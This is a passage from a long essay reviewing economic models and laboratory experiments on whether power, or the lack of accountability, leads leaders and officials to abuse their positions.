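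The alternative is to look at what candidates have done. Ethical Systems' *Are Jerks More Likely to Have Workplace Power?* quotes advice to get information from people who have seen the candidate at work, and a complaint that employers typically do not. Former subordinates would be the best people to ask, since a manager who flatters his superiors and bullies his staff will have excellent references from above. But this only works for candidates who have had subordinates. The points game suggests that other candidates' records may be nearly useless, because students with strong and weak moral identities took the same number of points when they were not thinking about power.

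A firm can partly get around this by giving a candidate a small amount of power, perhaps as acting head for six months, and watching what she does with it. The trial would catch people who cannot restrain themselves, but someone who wants the permanent post and knows the firm is watching has a strong reason to behave well until she gets it.

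## The view that missing accountability, not power, is what corrupts

When an acting head behaves well only until the firm confirms her in the post, she is doing what many economists would expect of almost anyone. They need not suppose that the post changed her or that she was worse than her colleagues to begin with. She behaved well while the firm was watching and she could lose the promotion, and stopped once the promotion was safe and nobody was watching.

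Robert Klitgaard, an American scholar of development, called corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion" in *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998). He allowed that some officials resist every temptation and that other honest ones resist most. But he thought many would give in when the bribes were large, the risk of being caught was small and the penalties were meagre.

### When abuse pays

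The standard version of the calculation comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. The two economists had in mind police officers, auditors and other enforcers, who can take money for looking the other way. Dismissal will deter them only if the job is worth keeping. Put as a rule, abuse pays when

gain > chance of getting caught × (penalty + value of keeping the post)

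The value of the post is how much better off the holder expects to be by staying than by taking the next best job.

Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing officer a £100,000 kickback. If caught, she would face a £200,000 penalty and lose a post worth £500,000 to her, a total loss of £700,000. With a 10% chance of getting caught, her expected loss is £70,000, which is less than the kickback, but at 20% it rises to £140,000, which is more. She breaks even at about 14%.

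Now suppose she is in her final term and must leave whatever she does. Keeping the post is worth nothing to her, so even at 20% her expected loss is only 40, and the kickback pays again, although she has the same job and the same auditor. Economists have tested this prediction on Brazilian mayors, who face term limits. One remedy is a pension that she forfeits if she is convicted. If it were worth 400, her expected loss would go back up to 120. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* reports that American states with stronger forfeiture laws seem to have less police misconduct, but describes its evidence as casual.

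Olken's *Corruption Lecture* calculates how much extra an employer must pay an official to keep her honest, assuming that if caught she loses the bribe and her job but pays no other penalty. If the bribe is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, she must earn 400 more than she could elsewhere. At 10% she must earn 900 more, so an employer who halves the number of audits has to more than double the premium. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the premium by selling the job for 400, which the official would earn back by staying honest. But Olken points out that once the state has collected the fee, it would gain by sacking her for no reason.

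On this view, powerful people need not behave worse than anyone else. A chief executive can usually gain more from a corrupt deal than a storekeeper, but she also has a more valuable post to lose. If auditors read all her contracts and nobody counts the stock, the storekeeper is the greater risk.

The value of a post can include money its holder expects to steal. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied an Indian scheme that entitles rural households to up to 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials stole from it by underpaying workers and by reporting days that nobody had worked. In May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, which made each invented day worth more, and officials reported more of them. But theft fell on projects that paid by output, where the rates had not changed. Niehaus and Sukhtankar's explanation is that officials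 now expected to steal more in the future, so they were less willing to risk losing their posts. They estimate that this caution made the rise in theft about 64% smaller than it would have been under a temporary wage increase, though some of the figures behind the estimate are imprecise.

A crackdown on one kind of theft can therefore encourage another. Suppose the purchasing officer's post is worth 500 to her, 300 of it from future kickbacks, and the firm closes off that source. Her expected loss at 20% falls from 140 to 80, so it becomes worthwhile for her to take the kickback she is being offered.

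Insecurity could have the same effect. *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) reports two field studies and a scenario experiment in which leaders who feared losing power acted more selfishly, especially in competitive organisations. The studies did not test the rule that a threat of dismissal restrains someone only if good conduct would save her job, but the result fits it.

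### Klitgaard's formula

Klitgaard put the same reasoning into a formula that anti-corruption campaigners still repeat, C = M + D − A, where corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. He meant that an official is likely to be corrupt if she alone controls something people want, can choose who gets it and how much, and answers to nobody. Monopoly and discretion increase the gain in Becker and Stigler's rule, while accountability covers the risk of getting caught and the penalty.

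If only one official in a town can license market stalls, and can refuse a trader without giving reasons, the formula suggests letting traders apply at more than one office, publishing the criteria and having somebody review refusals. In *How to Control Over-the-Counter Corruption*, Raghunandan (2019) says such remedies may work as textbooks describe for bribery at the counter.

The formula is misleading if taken literally as arithmetic, because monopoly and discretion have no common unit and behave more as if they multiplied each other than as if they were added. A clerk who is the only person selling a permit, but must sell it at a fixed price to everyone who asks, has a monopoly but very little to take a bribe for.

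Competition does not always help either. Two offices that issue the same licence will tend to undercut each other's bribes, which helps a trader who is entitled to the licence but also makes it cheaper for one who should have been refused. If a trader needs a licence from both offices, each can hold her up, and she may pay more in total than she would have paid a single official. Cutting discretion also does harm, since rules that stop an official from favouring her cousin also stop her from helping a trader whose case the rule-makers did not foresee. Klitgaard himself warned that controls could cost more than the corruption they prevent.

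The formula also leaves out how other officials behave. In a simple model by Olken, the chance of getting caught equals the share of officials who are honest. If the bribe is 100 and the job pays 100 more than the alternatives, an official can expect to earn more by staying honest only when more than half of officials are honest. One department could therefore stay honest while another with identical rules stays corrupt, and a temporary crackdown could make the corrupt one permanently honest. Klitgaard came to treat entrenched corruption as a separate problem, and in *Subverting Corruption* (2000) he put the fight against it in its own stage, after the work of making government less vulnerable.

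The formula also does not identify who will carry out the reforms. According to *Corruption and institutional design* (2017), Klitgaard's later recommendations rest on both the formula and a theory of how institutions change. He needed that theory because the people who could give up a monopoly are often the ones who profit from it.

### What happens when oversight arrives

If missing accountability is what corrupts, even people who have held power for years should behave better as soon as someone starts checking on them. Improvement should be slower if years of flattery have changed them.

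Olken describes a study of Buenos Aires hospitals that fits the first prediction fairly well. The city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in 1996, and the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky tracked what hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months. They rose again as monitoring eased, but at the end of 1997 they were still 9.7% below their original level. Better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only after monitoring eased. The rule can account for this, because close monitoring gives even a badly paid officer reason to be honest, and salary matters more when an officer has some chance of getting away with corruption.

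Olken's experiment in Indonesia shows that corruption can persist even when an audit is certain. He chose villages at random and told them, before they built a road with public money, that government auditors would definitely inspect it. The usual chance was 4%. He then took core samples from the finished roads and checked local prices to estimate what the villages had really spent. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in ordinary villages and 19% in audited ones. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages they inspected, but mostly over paperwork such as missing receipts, which is poor evidence for a prosecution, so a certain audit evidently did not make punishment certain. Audited villages also gave more of the jobs to officials' relatives, which the auditors did not check.

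Neither study varied how much power anyone had. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies that did, and found that accountability restrained powerful leaders but made much less difference to weak ones. Rus's doctoral dissertation, *The Dark Side of Leadership*, describes an earlier version of the work in detail. Each of 82 business students believed they were leading three subordinates, who did not exist, through a survival exercise by computer. Some leaders, chosen at random, could fire or reprimand their subordinates based on their evaluations, while the others could only give feedback. All of them then divided 420 points between themselves and the team, and each point bought an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Half had been told beforehand that the experimenter would interview them afterwards about their reasons.

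| Average points the leader kept | No interview | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Could fire or reprimand | 149 | 121 |
| Could only give feedback | 125 | 124 |

An equal split would have given the leader 105 points. The stronger leaders took 44 points more than that, but the prospect of an interview cut the excess to 16, so oversight had an immediate effect.

But Becker and Stigler's reasoning does not quite predict this result. The interview carried no penalty, and the experimenter had told the students that the number of points they took was of no interest. Their expected loss was zero, so the rule gave them no reason to hold back. Having to justify themselves to somebody seems to have restrained them.

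The left-hand column is a bigger problem for the view that power does not matter. Leaders who could only give feedback were just as free to take points for themselves and equally unaccountable, yet they took 24 fewer than the powerful leaders. Rus explains this by saying that people with little power feel answerable even when nobody is checking. Helen's firm would see the same pattern if new heads padded their expenses more than editors did, but only without audits. Power and missing accountability seem to work together here, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about twenty students and the stakes were lottery tickets.

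In a survey of 166 British managers, Rus found the same pattern. Managers who felt powerful reported taking undue credit, shifting blame and similar conduct less often if they also felt accountable, but accountability made almost no difference among those who felt less powerful. However, the managers were describing their own behaviour, and selfish ones may think of themselves as answerable to nobody.

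The kind of accountability matters too. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, studied decisions in which one person takes the risk and others bear the losses. Holding people to account for how they reached a decision made them less selfish and reduced the effects of power. Rus warns that judging leaders on results alone could backfire, because a manager who answers only for output may mistreat her staff to get it.

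Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, note that laboratory tasks barely hold participants accountable, whereas organisations normally do. A study in which students given power take more for themselves may therefore exaggerate how power affects a middle manager with a boss and an auditor, but may be a fair guide to how it affects a founder who has neither.

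### How much character matters

On the strict version of this view, character should make little difference, because most people will abuse a position when it pays and behave when it doesn't. This appeals to reformers, because audit schedules are easier to change than people. The evidence for the view is weaker than its appeal. In the points game that DeCelles and her colleagues ran, people who had recalled having power took more or less than others depending on how much being moral mattered to them. Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010), in *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, likewise found that power did not make leaders selfish in itself. Powerful leaders followed their own beliefs about how a leader should act, while weaker ones relied on information about performance.

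The rule can account for this if it counts a guilty conscience as a loss. At a 10% chance of detection, the purchasing officer's expected gain from the kickback is 30, so she will refuse it if feeling like a thief would bother her more than losing 30. In her final term, the expected gain at the same 10% is 80, so her scruples have to be nearly three times as strong. Character therefore matters most where oversight is weak. Weak oversight may also affect who applies, since an unaudited post is worth more to people who would exploit it, so the selection argument could be true partly because accountability is missing.

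If the rule counts conscience as a cost, it risks counting anything a person wants as a gain, and then it would fit any conduct. An inquisitor who burns heretics gets no kickback, for example, but an economist could say that he gains satisfaction from saving souls. The rule is most useful for misconduct done for money, such as bribery and theft.

### Power over the overseers

The most serious reply to this view is that powerful people can lower their own chance of getting caught. A founder may choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him, and a head of department may write the appraisal of the finance officer who queries her expense claims. Niehaus and Sukhtankar note that Indian officials' superiors use transfers to punish misconduct, and that political parties use them to hand out favours. Anyone who can transfer a corrupt official to an undesirable post can probably do the same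 to an inspector.

A power-holder can make cheating worthwhile without corrupting the overseer outright. If the purchasing officer persuades the auditor to read fewer contracts, and her own risk of being caught falls from 20% to 10%, the kickback that was not worth taking becomes worth taking. Heavy penalties can make this worse. An officer who has already taken a kickback stands to lose 700 if caught, so cutting her risk by ten points is worth 70 to her. If the penalty rises from 200 to 1,200, the same cut is worth 170. The higher penalty deters people who have not yet cheated, but it gives people who have already cheated a stronger reason to get rid of the auditor.

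Klitgaard considered the objection that the people at the top may themselves be corrupt. He replied that leaders had already accepted market reforms that reduced their personal control, and that elections were bringing in reformers who lacked know-how more than will. He advised governments to convict some "big fish" early, starting with members of the ruling party. His answer was optimistic even in 1998, and it relies on voters who can remove a leader. A company's staff and customers have no such vote, and a founder with most of the voting shares can win every shareholder vote.

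Overseers do sometimes resist corruption. Olken compared the Indonesian auditors' scores with those of his own engineers and found enough agreement to rule out widespread bribery of the auditors. The auditors worked for a central government agency, so the village officials had no obvious power over their careers.

If power lets people escape oversight, then power often causes the lack of accountability, without changing anyone's character. Helen's firm would then have to worry more about who can appoint, pay and dismiss its auditor than about how many receipts he reads. The chief executive would be the hardest case, because someone who doesn't depend on her for a job has to check her expenses.

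## Experiments that give people real power

No firm is likely to hold Helen's lottery for headships, but researchers have run small versions of it in university laboratories. They drew lots to decide who would have power over whom, put real money at stake and recorded what the winners did. Many other studies only ask people to remember or imagine having power. In 1972 Kipnis gave participants powers as supervisors, but they had no way to profit from them.

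### Leaders whose followers have no say

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, designed a game that other researchers have since copied. For their first study, they recruited 478 students from business classes at a Swiss university and randomly picked 162 as leaders. Each leader chose once how to divide points with anonymous followers who sat in the same room and had no say. A hundred points were worth $5.60. The researchers also randomly assigned each leader either one follower or three, and either three options for dividing the points or four.

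| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (leaders with four options only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Apart from "default", these labels are the researchers' own, and the leaders did not see them. Compared with the default, the antisocial option gives the leader 50 more points and her followers 60 fewer in total. The very antisocial option gives her 150 more and them 180 fewer. Under both options, followers lose six points for every five the leader gains, so the group as a whole ends up with less.

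Bendahan and colleagues estimated that 39% of leaders with one follower and three options would choose an antisocial option. The estimate was 61% for leaders with three followers, 59% for those with a fourth option and 78% for those with both. A separate group of students, who only read descriptions of the game, agreed that more followers and more options meant more power.

These choices are hard to call corrupt, because the experimenters had offered the option and nobody had told the leaders that taking it was wrong. Bendahan and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit, and their second study includes a norm that leaders could break.

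### What it costs to break a norm

Their explanation of why power should matter is a small piece of algebra. A leader wants money, but she also feels bad about taking more than others think acceptable. Write *x* for the amount she takes, *n* for the most that the norm allows and *p* for her power. Her satisfaction is then

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is the money she starts with, l is what she gains from each unit she takes, and c(p) is the guilt she feels for each unit beyond the norm. The last term is zero until x passes n, so she always takes as much as the norm allows. She goes further only if l is greater than c(p). The formula becomes a theory of power because Bendahan and colleagues assume that c falls as p rises.

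Suppose each point a leader takes beyond the norm brings her a benefit of 1 and guilt equivalent to a loss of 1.2. Taking 50 extra points would leave her 10 worse off, so she stops at the norm. If more power cuts the guilt to 0.8 a point, taking 50 leaves her 10 better off and taking 150 leaves her 30 better off, so she takes all she can. Nobody audits her in either case, so by Becker and Stigler's rule her expected loss from being caught is zero, and only guilt can restrain her.

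### Breaking a norm one has endorsed

In the second study, the students set the norm themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked 270 of them which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers then told everyone the result.

The analysis covers 168 leaders, each of whom made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All of them began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two, picked at random, received two more followers for the second stage and the very antisocial option for the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. Leaders earned $59 on average and $98 at most.

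Almost all the leaders had said in the poll that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option. Of those whose power stayed low, 47% avoided it throughout the second and third stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Gaining power raised the proportion who chose it at least once from just over half to about four in five.

Their behaviour also changed over time. The researchers estimated the probability that a leader would choose an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage. For leaders who gained power it rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for the others it stayed between 13% and 15%. The rise to 25%, when leaders had only gained followers, could easily be due to chance, and the larger rise to 39% came when they also gained the fourth option.

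Some weeks earlier the students had taken a personality test and given saliva samples. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but gaining power worsened their conduct about as much as it did that of other leaders. This is hard to reconcile with the points game that DeCelles and her colleagues ran, in which people with a strong moral identity took less after recalling a time when they had power. People may find it easier to live up to their principles when they are only remembering power. But only 72 leaders in the Swiss study gained power, so it could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty.

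In the statistical model, gaining power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. This resembles the finding by Mead and colleagues about entitlement, though the two teams measured testosterone differently. According to PsyPost, Mead's team looked at whether each of 206 people had high testosterone for their sex. Bendahan and colleagues used the raw level and adjusted for sex separately, because men in their sample had over five times as much testosterone as women and they thought it wrong to treat a high-testosterone woman as equivalent to a high-testosterone man. The agreement between the two studies is mildly encouraging, but it is not a replication.

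### A changed leader or a bigger temptation?

The fourth option raises what a leader can gain by abusing her position, from 50 points to 150. People who would refuse 50 points might take 150 even if having power hasn't changed them.

Bendahan and colleagues' formula rules out this possibility because it makes guilt proportional to the amount taken. A leader who loses 1.2 in guilt for every point she gains will refuse any sum, so if she takes the large option when it appears, the formula implies that her guilt per point has fallen. (They mention a version in which guilt grows faster than the sum, which would make the large option even less tempting.) But guilt may not grow with the amount. If breaking the norm at all makes a leader feel like a cheat, and she would give up 80 points to avoid that feeling, she will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in her conscience.

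When a leader has more followers, her gain stays at 50 points but each follower loses less. A single follower loses 60 points, or $3.36, while three followers lose 20 points each, or $1.12. A leader who cares about how badly any one person fares therefore has less reason to feel guilty when she has more followers. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that politicians who steal public money also take only a little from each taxpayer. That is a good reason to study choices like these, but it describes a temptation that comes with high office, and someone might give in to it on her first day without having changed at all.

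Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022), in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses*, brought 640 students into a laboratory and let half of them, the "robbers", take up to half the earnings of 16 other participants, or about €100. More than half of the robbers took the maximum, and over 80% took at least a third. Yet when the same students had €10 to divide with one other person, who had no say, they tended to give some away.

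*Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers' own account of the study, explains the contrast with some arithmetic. Someone who keeps all of a 10-unit sum has 100% of it and the other person has nothing, a gap of 100 percentage points. Someone who starts with 10 units and takes 5 from each of 16 people who also have 10 ends up with 90 of the 170 units. That is 53%, against about 3% for each victim, a gap of only 50 points. A person who dislikes inequality equally in both situations will therefore find it easier to take from the crowd. VoxEU's *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* describes a similar experiment, in which about a quarter of the most generous participants took the maximum once the cost was large and spread over many people.

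The same students were generous when dividing €10 and greedy when they could rob 16 victims, all within one experiment. Having more power as a robber could have changed them, but any such change would have had to come and go very quickly.

Giurge and colleagues repeated Bendahan's one-shot game with business students at another European university, paying €5 for every 100 points. They analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Their results help separate the effect of followers from the effect of options.

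| Leader's position | Antisocial choices, Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Antisocial choices, Giurge and colleagues (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

In Switzerland, two extra followers raised the rate of antisocial choices by about 20 percentage points, but in the repeat they made no clear difference. The fourth option raised the rate in both experiments, so the more reliable result is also the one that temptation explains most easily. The choices in the repeat also fit that explanation. With three options, 25% of leaders chose the antisocial one. With four, 29% still chose it, and another 22% chose the very antisocial one. This is roughly what we would expect if some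 people would turn down €2.50 but not €7.50.

Even the effect of the fourth option is a little fragile. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they put these leaders back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant in their main analyses. They suggest that leaders who could tell who their followers were may have been less willing to take from them, but that is a lot to infer from so few people.

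After the leaders learned how much power they had, but before they chose, Giurge and colleagues gave them a standard test of moral reasoning. It presented three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose to a patient in pain, and asked them to pick the considerations that mattered most in deciding. The score is the percentage of those considerations that appeal to principles such as justice or the common good. The average was 39, and leaders with three followers scored about six points lower than leaders with one.

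There was nothing to steal in the dilemma about the doctor, so temptation does not directly explain this result, which is the best sign in these experiments that power affected how people thought. However, leaders with four options took more than those with three without reasoning any worse, and leaders with three followers reasoned worse than those with one without taking any more. Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that poorer reasoning led to more selfish choices, but this depended on the statistical model. It is also possible that leaders who already knew the payoffs were adjusting their principles to suit what they meant to take.

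A cleaner test would keep the temptation fixed and vary only the power. Bendahan and colleagues propose a test in which a leader's options towards her original follower stay the same while she gains followers and options elsewhere. If she then takes more from the original follower, a bigger temptation cannot be the reason. Rus's survival exercise already came close to this, since every leader divided the same 420 points and those who could fire people still kept more, at least when they expected no interview.

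The distinction also affects what a firm should do. If power itself lowers guilt, taking the hiring budget away from Helen might make her more careful with her expenses too. If she is merely responding to temptation, losing the budget will only stop her misusing it.

### Thirty rounds with the same punisher

The Swiss and Dutch-run experiments gave leaders little time to get used to their power. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) left people in charge for thirty rounds. They put 384 participants in Bonn into 96 groups of four. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, so the group got back two tokens for each one it put in. Each member got back only half of every token she contributed, so she earned most by keeping her own tokens while the others contributed.

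In every group, one member chosen at random was the punisher for the whole game. She saw what the others had contributed and could deduct tokens from their earnings at no cost to herself, and nobody could deduct anything from her. Some punishers could deduct up to 30 tokens in each round, enough to cancel the 10 tokens that each of the other three could gain by contributing nothing. Others could deduct up to 120, enough to wipe out everything the three had earned. The larger amount made the punisher more threatening but, in principle, gave her no new way to make money. This design therefore comes closer than Bendahan's to changing power without changing temptation.

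Hoeft and Mill counted a fine as abuse when the punisher had contributed less than the person she fined, and they measured the abuse by the difference. If she put in 5 tokens and fined a member who had put in 18, the abuse was 13 tokens. In half the groups, members learned what each person, including the punisher, had contributed, and in the other half they learned only the total.

| Punisher's tokens and what others saw | Abused at least once | Share of rounds with abuse, among those who abused | Average abuse in tokens |
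|---|---|---|---|
| 30, total only | 21 of 24 | 61% | 7.2 |
| 30, each contribution | 20 of 24 | 53% | 5.8 |
| 120, total only | 20 of 24 | 77% | 8.5 |
| 120, each contribution | 19 of 24 | 45% | 4.0 |

Of the 96 punishers, 80 (83%) abused the role at least once in thirty rounds, and most abused it in more than ten. On average they contributed 9.4 tokens a round, while the people they policed contributed 16.2. At those averages, a punisher earned about 40 tokens a round and each of the others about 33, even before fines.

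These figures do not show that power made the punishers worse. The punisher was the only group member whom nobody could fine. The others gave 16.2 tokens when they could be fined, and any of them might have kept back as many as she did in her place. The experiment had no members who could neither fine others nor be fined, so it cannot separate the effect of having power over others from the effect of being safe from fines.

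Comparing punishers who had 30 tokens with those who had 120 is more informative. Where members saw only the total, the stronger punishers abused their role somewhat more on average, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The gap widened during the game, as abuse grew by about 0.17 tokens a round among stronger punishers (roughly 5 tokens over the whole game) and about 0.07 a round among weaker ones (roughly 2).

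This is close to what Acton would have predicted, but it could have happened without any decline in the punishers' conscience. Their own contributions hardly changed over time, while the amount they demanded from everyone else rose. People who had been fined usually gave more in the next round, so punishers could learn that fines worked and ask for more. This is a milder form of Kipnis's cycle, in which a supervisor whose threats succeed makes more of them.

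Letting members see each contribution cut abuse by the stronger punishers by more than half, from 8.5 tokens to 4.0. Abuse by the weaker punishers fell from 7.2 to 5.8, which could be chance, and it grew slightly faster over time when others could see what they gave. Hoeft and Mill had expected the opposite, reasoning that very powerful people would not care who was watching. They suggest that strong punishers who are watched come to see their position as a responsibility, while weaker ones worry about keeping theirs. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and each condition had only 24 groups. But Rus also found that accountability mainly restrained powerful leaders, probably because weak ones took little to begin with. That cannot explain the Bonn result, because the weaker punishers there abused their role freely.

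The others could see the punisher's contribution but could do nothing about it, so the effect probably came from shame or concern for her reputation. Both depend on what the people watching think is acceptable, and that can shift. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* reports a similar experiment in which people generally agreed that it was wrong for those in power to contribute little while forcing others to contribute more. Those who happened to have been treated this way thought it less wrong than those who had not. In Bendahan and colleagues' formula, n had gone up. A leader whose victims get used to her can take more without feeling any guiltier, and an observer would see her conduct get steadily worse.

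### From students to ministers

Students in these games usually have far less to gain than a minister or chief executive. In the Bonn experiment, Hoeft and Mill paid each participant either for one round of the game or for a separate task. A punisher who kept back seven tokens in a round earned an extra 3.5 tokens, worth about €1, but the round had only a one in 60 chance of counting, so her expected gain was less than two cents. It is hard to know whether someone who does that would steal two million, because she may be trying to beat the other players rather than make money.

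However, larger stakes do not obviously make people more honest. In Bendahan's second study, leaders played for tens of dollars, and most broke the norm. The robbers could gain about €100, although the University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses* explains that only one robber's decision in each group of 16 took effect.

Students may also differ from people with careers. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) ran the robber game with both students and finance professionals. In their repeat of the original version, 68% of student robbers took the maximum. In a new version that let robbers take everything, students took 69% of their victims' money on average and professionals took 65%, with up to €300 at stake for each professional. The gap disappeared in most analyses once the researchers allowed for differences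 such as age and sex. The victims had expected professionals to take more than students. Pairs who had to agree on a decision took about as much as people deciding alone.

So the behaviour is not limited to twenty-one-year-olds. But Bachler and colleagues did not vary anyone's power, so their study cannot show that gaining power affects professionals as it affects students. In Bendahan's second study, younger leaders got worse faster than older ones, which might mean the results exaggerate what power does to people in their fifties. Almost all the leaders were close to 21, though, so this trend is weak evidence about people thirty years older.

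A bigger problem is that Bendahan's leaders could not lose their posts, go to prison or be exposed in the press. The researchers say future games should include a chance of getting caught. As with the laboratory tasks that Schaerer and colleagues discussed, the rates probably overstate how often someone watched by auditors and a hostile press would steal.

Real posts also come with duties, which these games mostly leave out. Hoeft and Mill deliberately told punishers nothing about how they should behave, and some may have thought that monitoring the others was their contribution. A finance minister takes an oath and has officials who will tell her which payments are illegal, so she cannot misuse public money as innocently. Those duties might restrain her, or she might come to think the rules apply to other people. A game without rules cannot test which would happen.

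An hour in a laboratory also does not allow for flattery or filtered information, so if power corrupts mainly through these, the experiments will understate the effect. And because the experiments assign power by lottery, they show what it does to people who never sought it, while ministers and chief executives have competed for theirs, often for decades.

For these reasons, the 78% in Bendahan's first study is not an estimate of how many ministers would steal. The differences between groups are a better guide than the rates, because the leaders in each group faced the same artificial conditions. But the groups in that study differed partly in the size of the prize. The study therefore gives stronger support to a warning against giving one person a large, unsupervised opportunity to take from many others than to Acton's claim about what power does to character.

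## How well the wider research on power holds up

Few studies of power pay people real money for real decisions. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments published up to 2015. More than half of the manipulations in those experiments gave participants no actual power and instead had them remember having it, imagine having it or act it out.

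### Remembering power

The most common method is the recall task, which Galinsky and his co-authors introduced in 2003. Some participants write about a time when they had power over another person, while others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about something neutral, such as a trip to a grocery store. DeCelles and her colleagues used a version of it before their points game. Researchers assume that the memory revives the state of mind that goes with power. The task is cheap to run and works online. Researchers assign the topics at random, so selection cannot explain the results.

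The weakness of this writing task is that participants can guess what the researcher is looking for. They read the word "power" and then answer questions about something else, such as whether they would break a rule. Someone who has just written about bossing her younger brother around can connect the two, and if she knows Acton's famous sentence, she can guess which answer the researcher expects. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. If she answers as she thinks a powerful person would, the researcher is measuring her willingness to go along with him. Many researchers make this more likely by asking participants how powerful they feel before the main task begins.

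Khademi and her colleagues compared the recall task with giving people a small amount of real power. In their version, one participant divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could keep none, while a comparison participant only watched. In a pretest with 606 people, both methods produced a large difference in how powerful people felt. But 44% of those who did the recall task guessed that the study was about power or control, compared with 15% in the lottery version.

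The main experiment, with 1,632 people, was about risk because earlier studies had repeatedly found that power makes people bolder. Participants took real risks for money in two tasks and, between the tasks, described their own appetite for risk. Power slightly raised their reported appetite for risk but had no significant effect on risk-taking in either paid task. Both the recall task and the question about feeling powerful increased the share of participants who guessed the hypothesis.

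This is more a warning about method than a finding about powerful people. Each lottery ticket was worth about ten cents on average, so the people handing them out had very little power, and taking a risk is not misconduct. Christian Zehnder, one of the researchers, also worked on the Swiss experiment with leaders, so he already favoured experiments that give participants real power. Still, the effect appeared only where a participant could please the researcher at no cost. Studies that ask people how acceptable cheating would be may have the same problem.

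### High power or low power?

An experiment comparing people who recall having power with people who recall lacking it also needs a group who recall an ordinary day, to show whether power or powerlessness changed behaviour. Suppose the first group takes eight points from a shared pool and the second takes five. If the ordinary-day group takes five, power has made the first group greedier, but if it takes eight, power has had no effect and powerlessness has made the second group more restrained.

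Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 published studies and found that 257 of them (64%) had no control group. Of the rest, 68 compared both high and low power with a control group, 71 compared only high power with one, and three compared only low power. Even so, in more than half of the studies without a control group, the researchers credited the result to high power, and in about 6% they credited it to low power.

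Even hundreds of sound experiments could give the wrong impression if they compared powerful people only with powerless ones. They would seem to show that power makes people act, take and interrupt, when part of the difference might be that having a boss makes people hold back. This matters a great deal for Acton's claim. If that explained the whole difference, a head of department would merely be behaving as most people do when they have no superior to worry about. The points game avoids this problem because its comparison group wrote about an ordinary day.

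Schaerer and his colleagues then ran two experiments that included the missing group. People with low power acted less than others, as the usual theory predicts. But they were just as inclined as people with high power to treat others as tools, and both groups were more inclined to do so than people in equal relationships. Perhaps unequal relationships make both sides calculating, so that an employee sees her manager mainly as the person who signs off her leave.

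Lack of power can also encourage dishonesty. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* (Li, Chen and Hildreth, 2022) reports four studies of lies that make the liar look more accomplished. Among 230 executives, those with less power in their organisations were more likely to lie about their achievements at work. Among 164 doctoral students, those with less power were more likely to lie about their publications. In two further studies, with more than 500 people each, employees with less power were more likely to claim falsely that they had signed a business contract. Li and her colleagues think people with less power feel undervalued and inflate their record to make up for it. An exercise that boosted people's sense of their own worth weakened the effect.

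A simpler explanation for the first two studies may be that senior people have more real achievements and less need to invent any. Either way, who lies more depends on the kind of lie. Li and her colleagues accept the earlier evidence that powerful people are more willing to cheat for money, and cite research in which people with less power were more willing to cheat for somebody else's benefit. A firm that checked only its managers' expenses would miss false claims on junior employees' CVs, though a false CV usually does less damage than a director's fraud.

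### Adding the studies together

The largest meta-analysis on power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, 2025), pools 813 samples containing 269,534 people, so chance differences between studies tend to cancel out. Sabey and colleagues found good support for the theory that power draws people towards rewards while lack of power makes them watch for threats. Power was more strongly linked to the reward side, such as good mood and uninhibited behaviour, than to the threat side.

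Tyler Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that power is "like caffeine". He said people with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. According to the school's article, feeling powerful also affects people more than feeling powerless does. The stronger links on the reward side don't establish this, because each link covers the whole range from low power to high and doesn't show which end is responsible.

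Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 245 samples on behaviour alone and separated the good conduct from the bad.

| Kind of behaviour | Pooled correlation with power |
|---|---|
| Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 0.21 |
| Competing, dishonesty, aggression, serving oneself | 0.19 |
| Helping, altruism | −0.07 (could be chance) |
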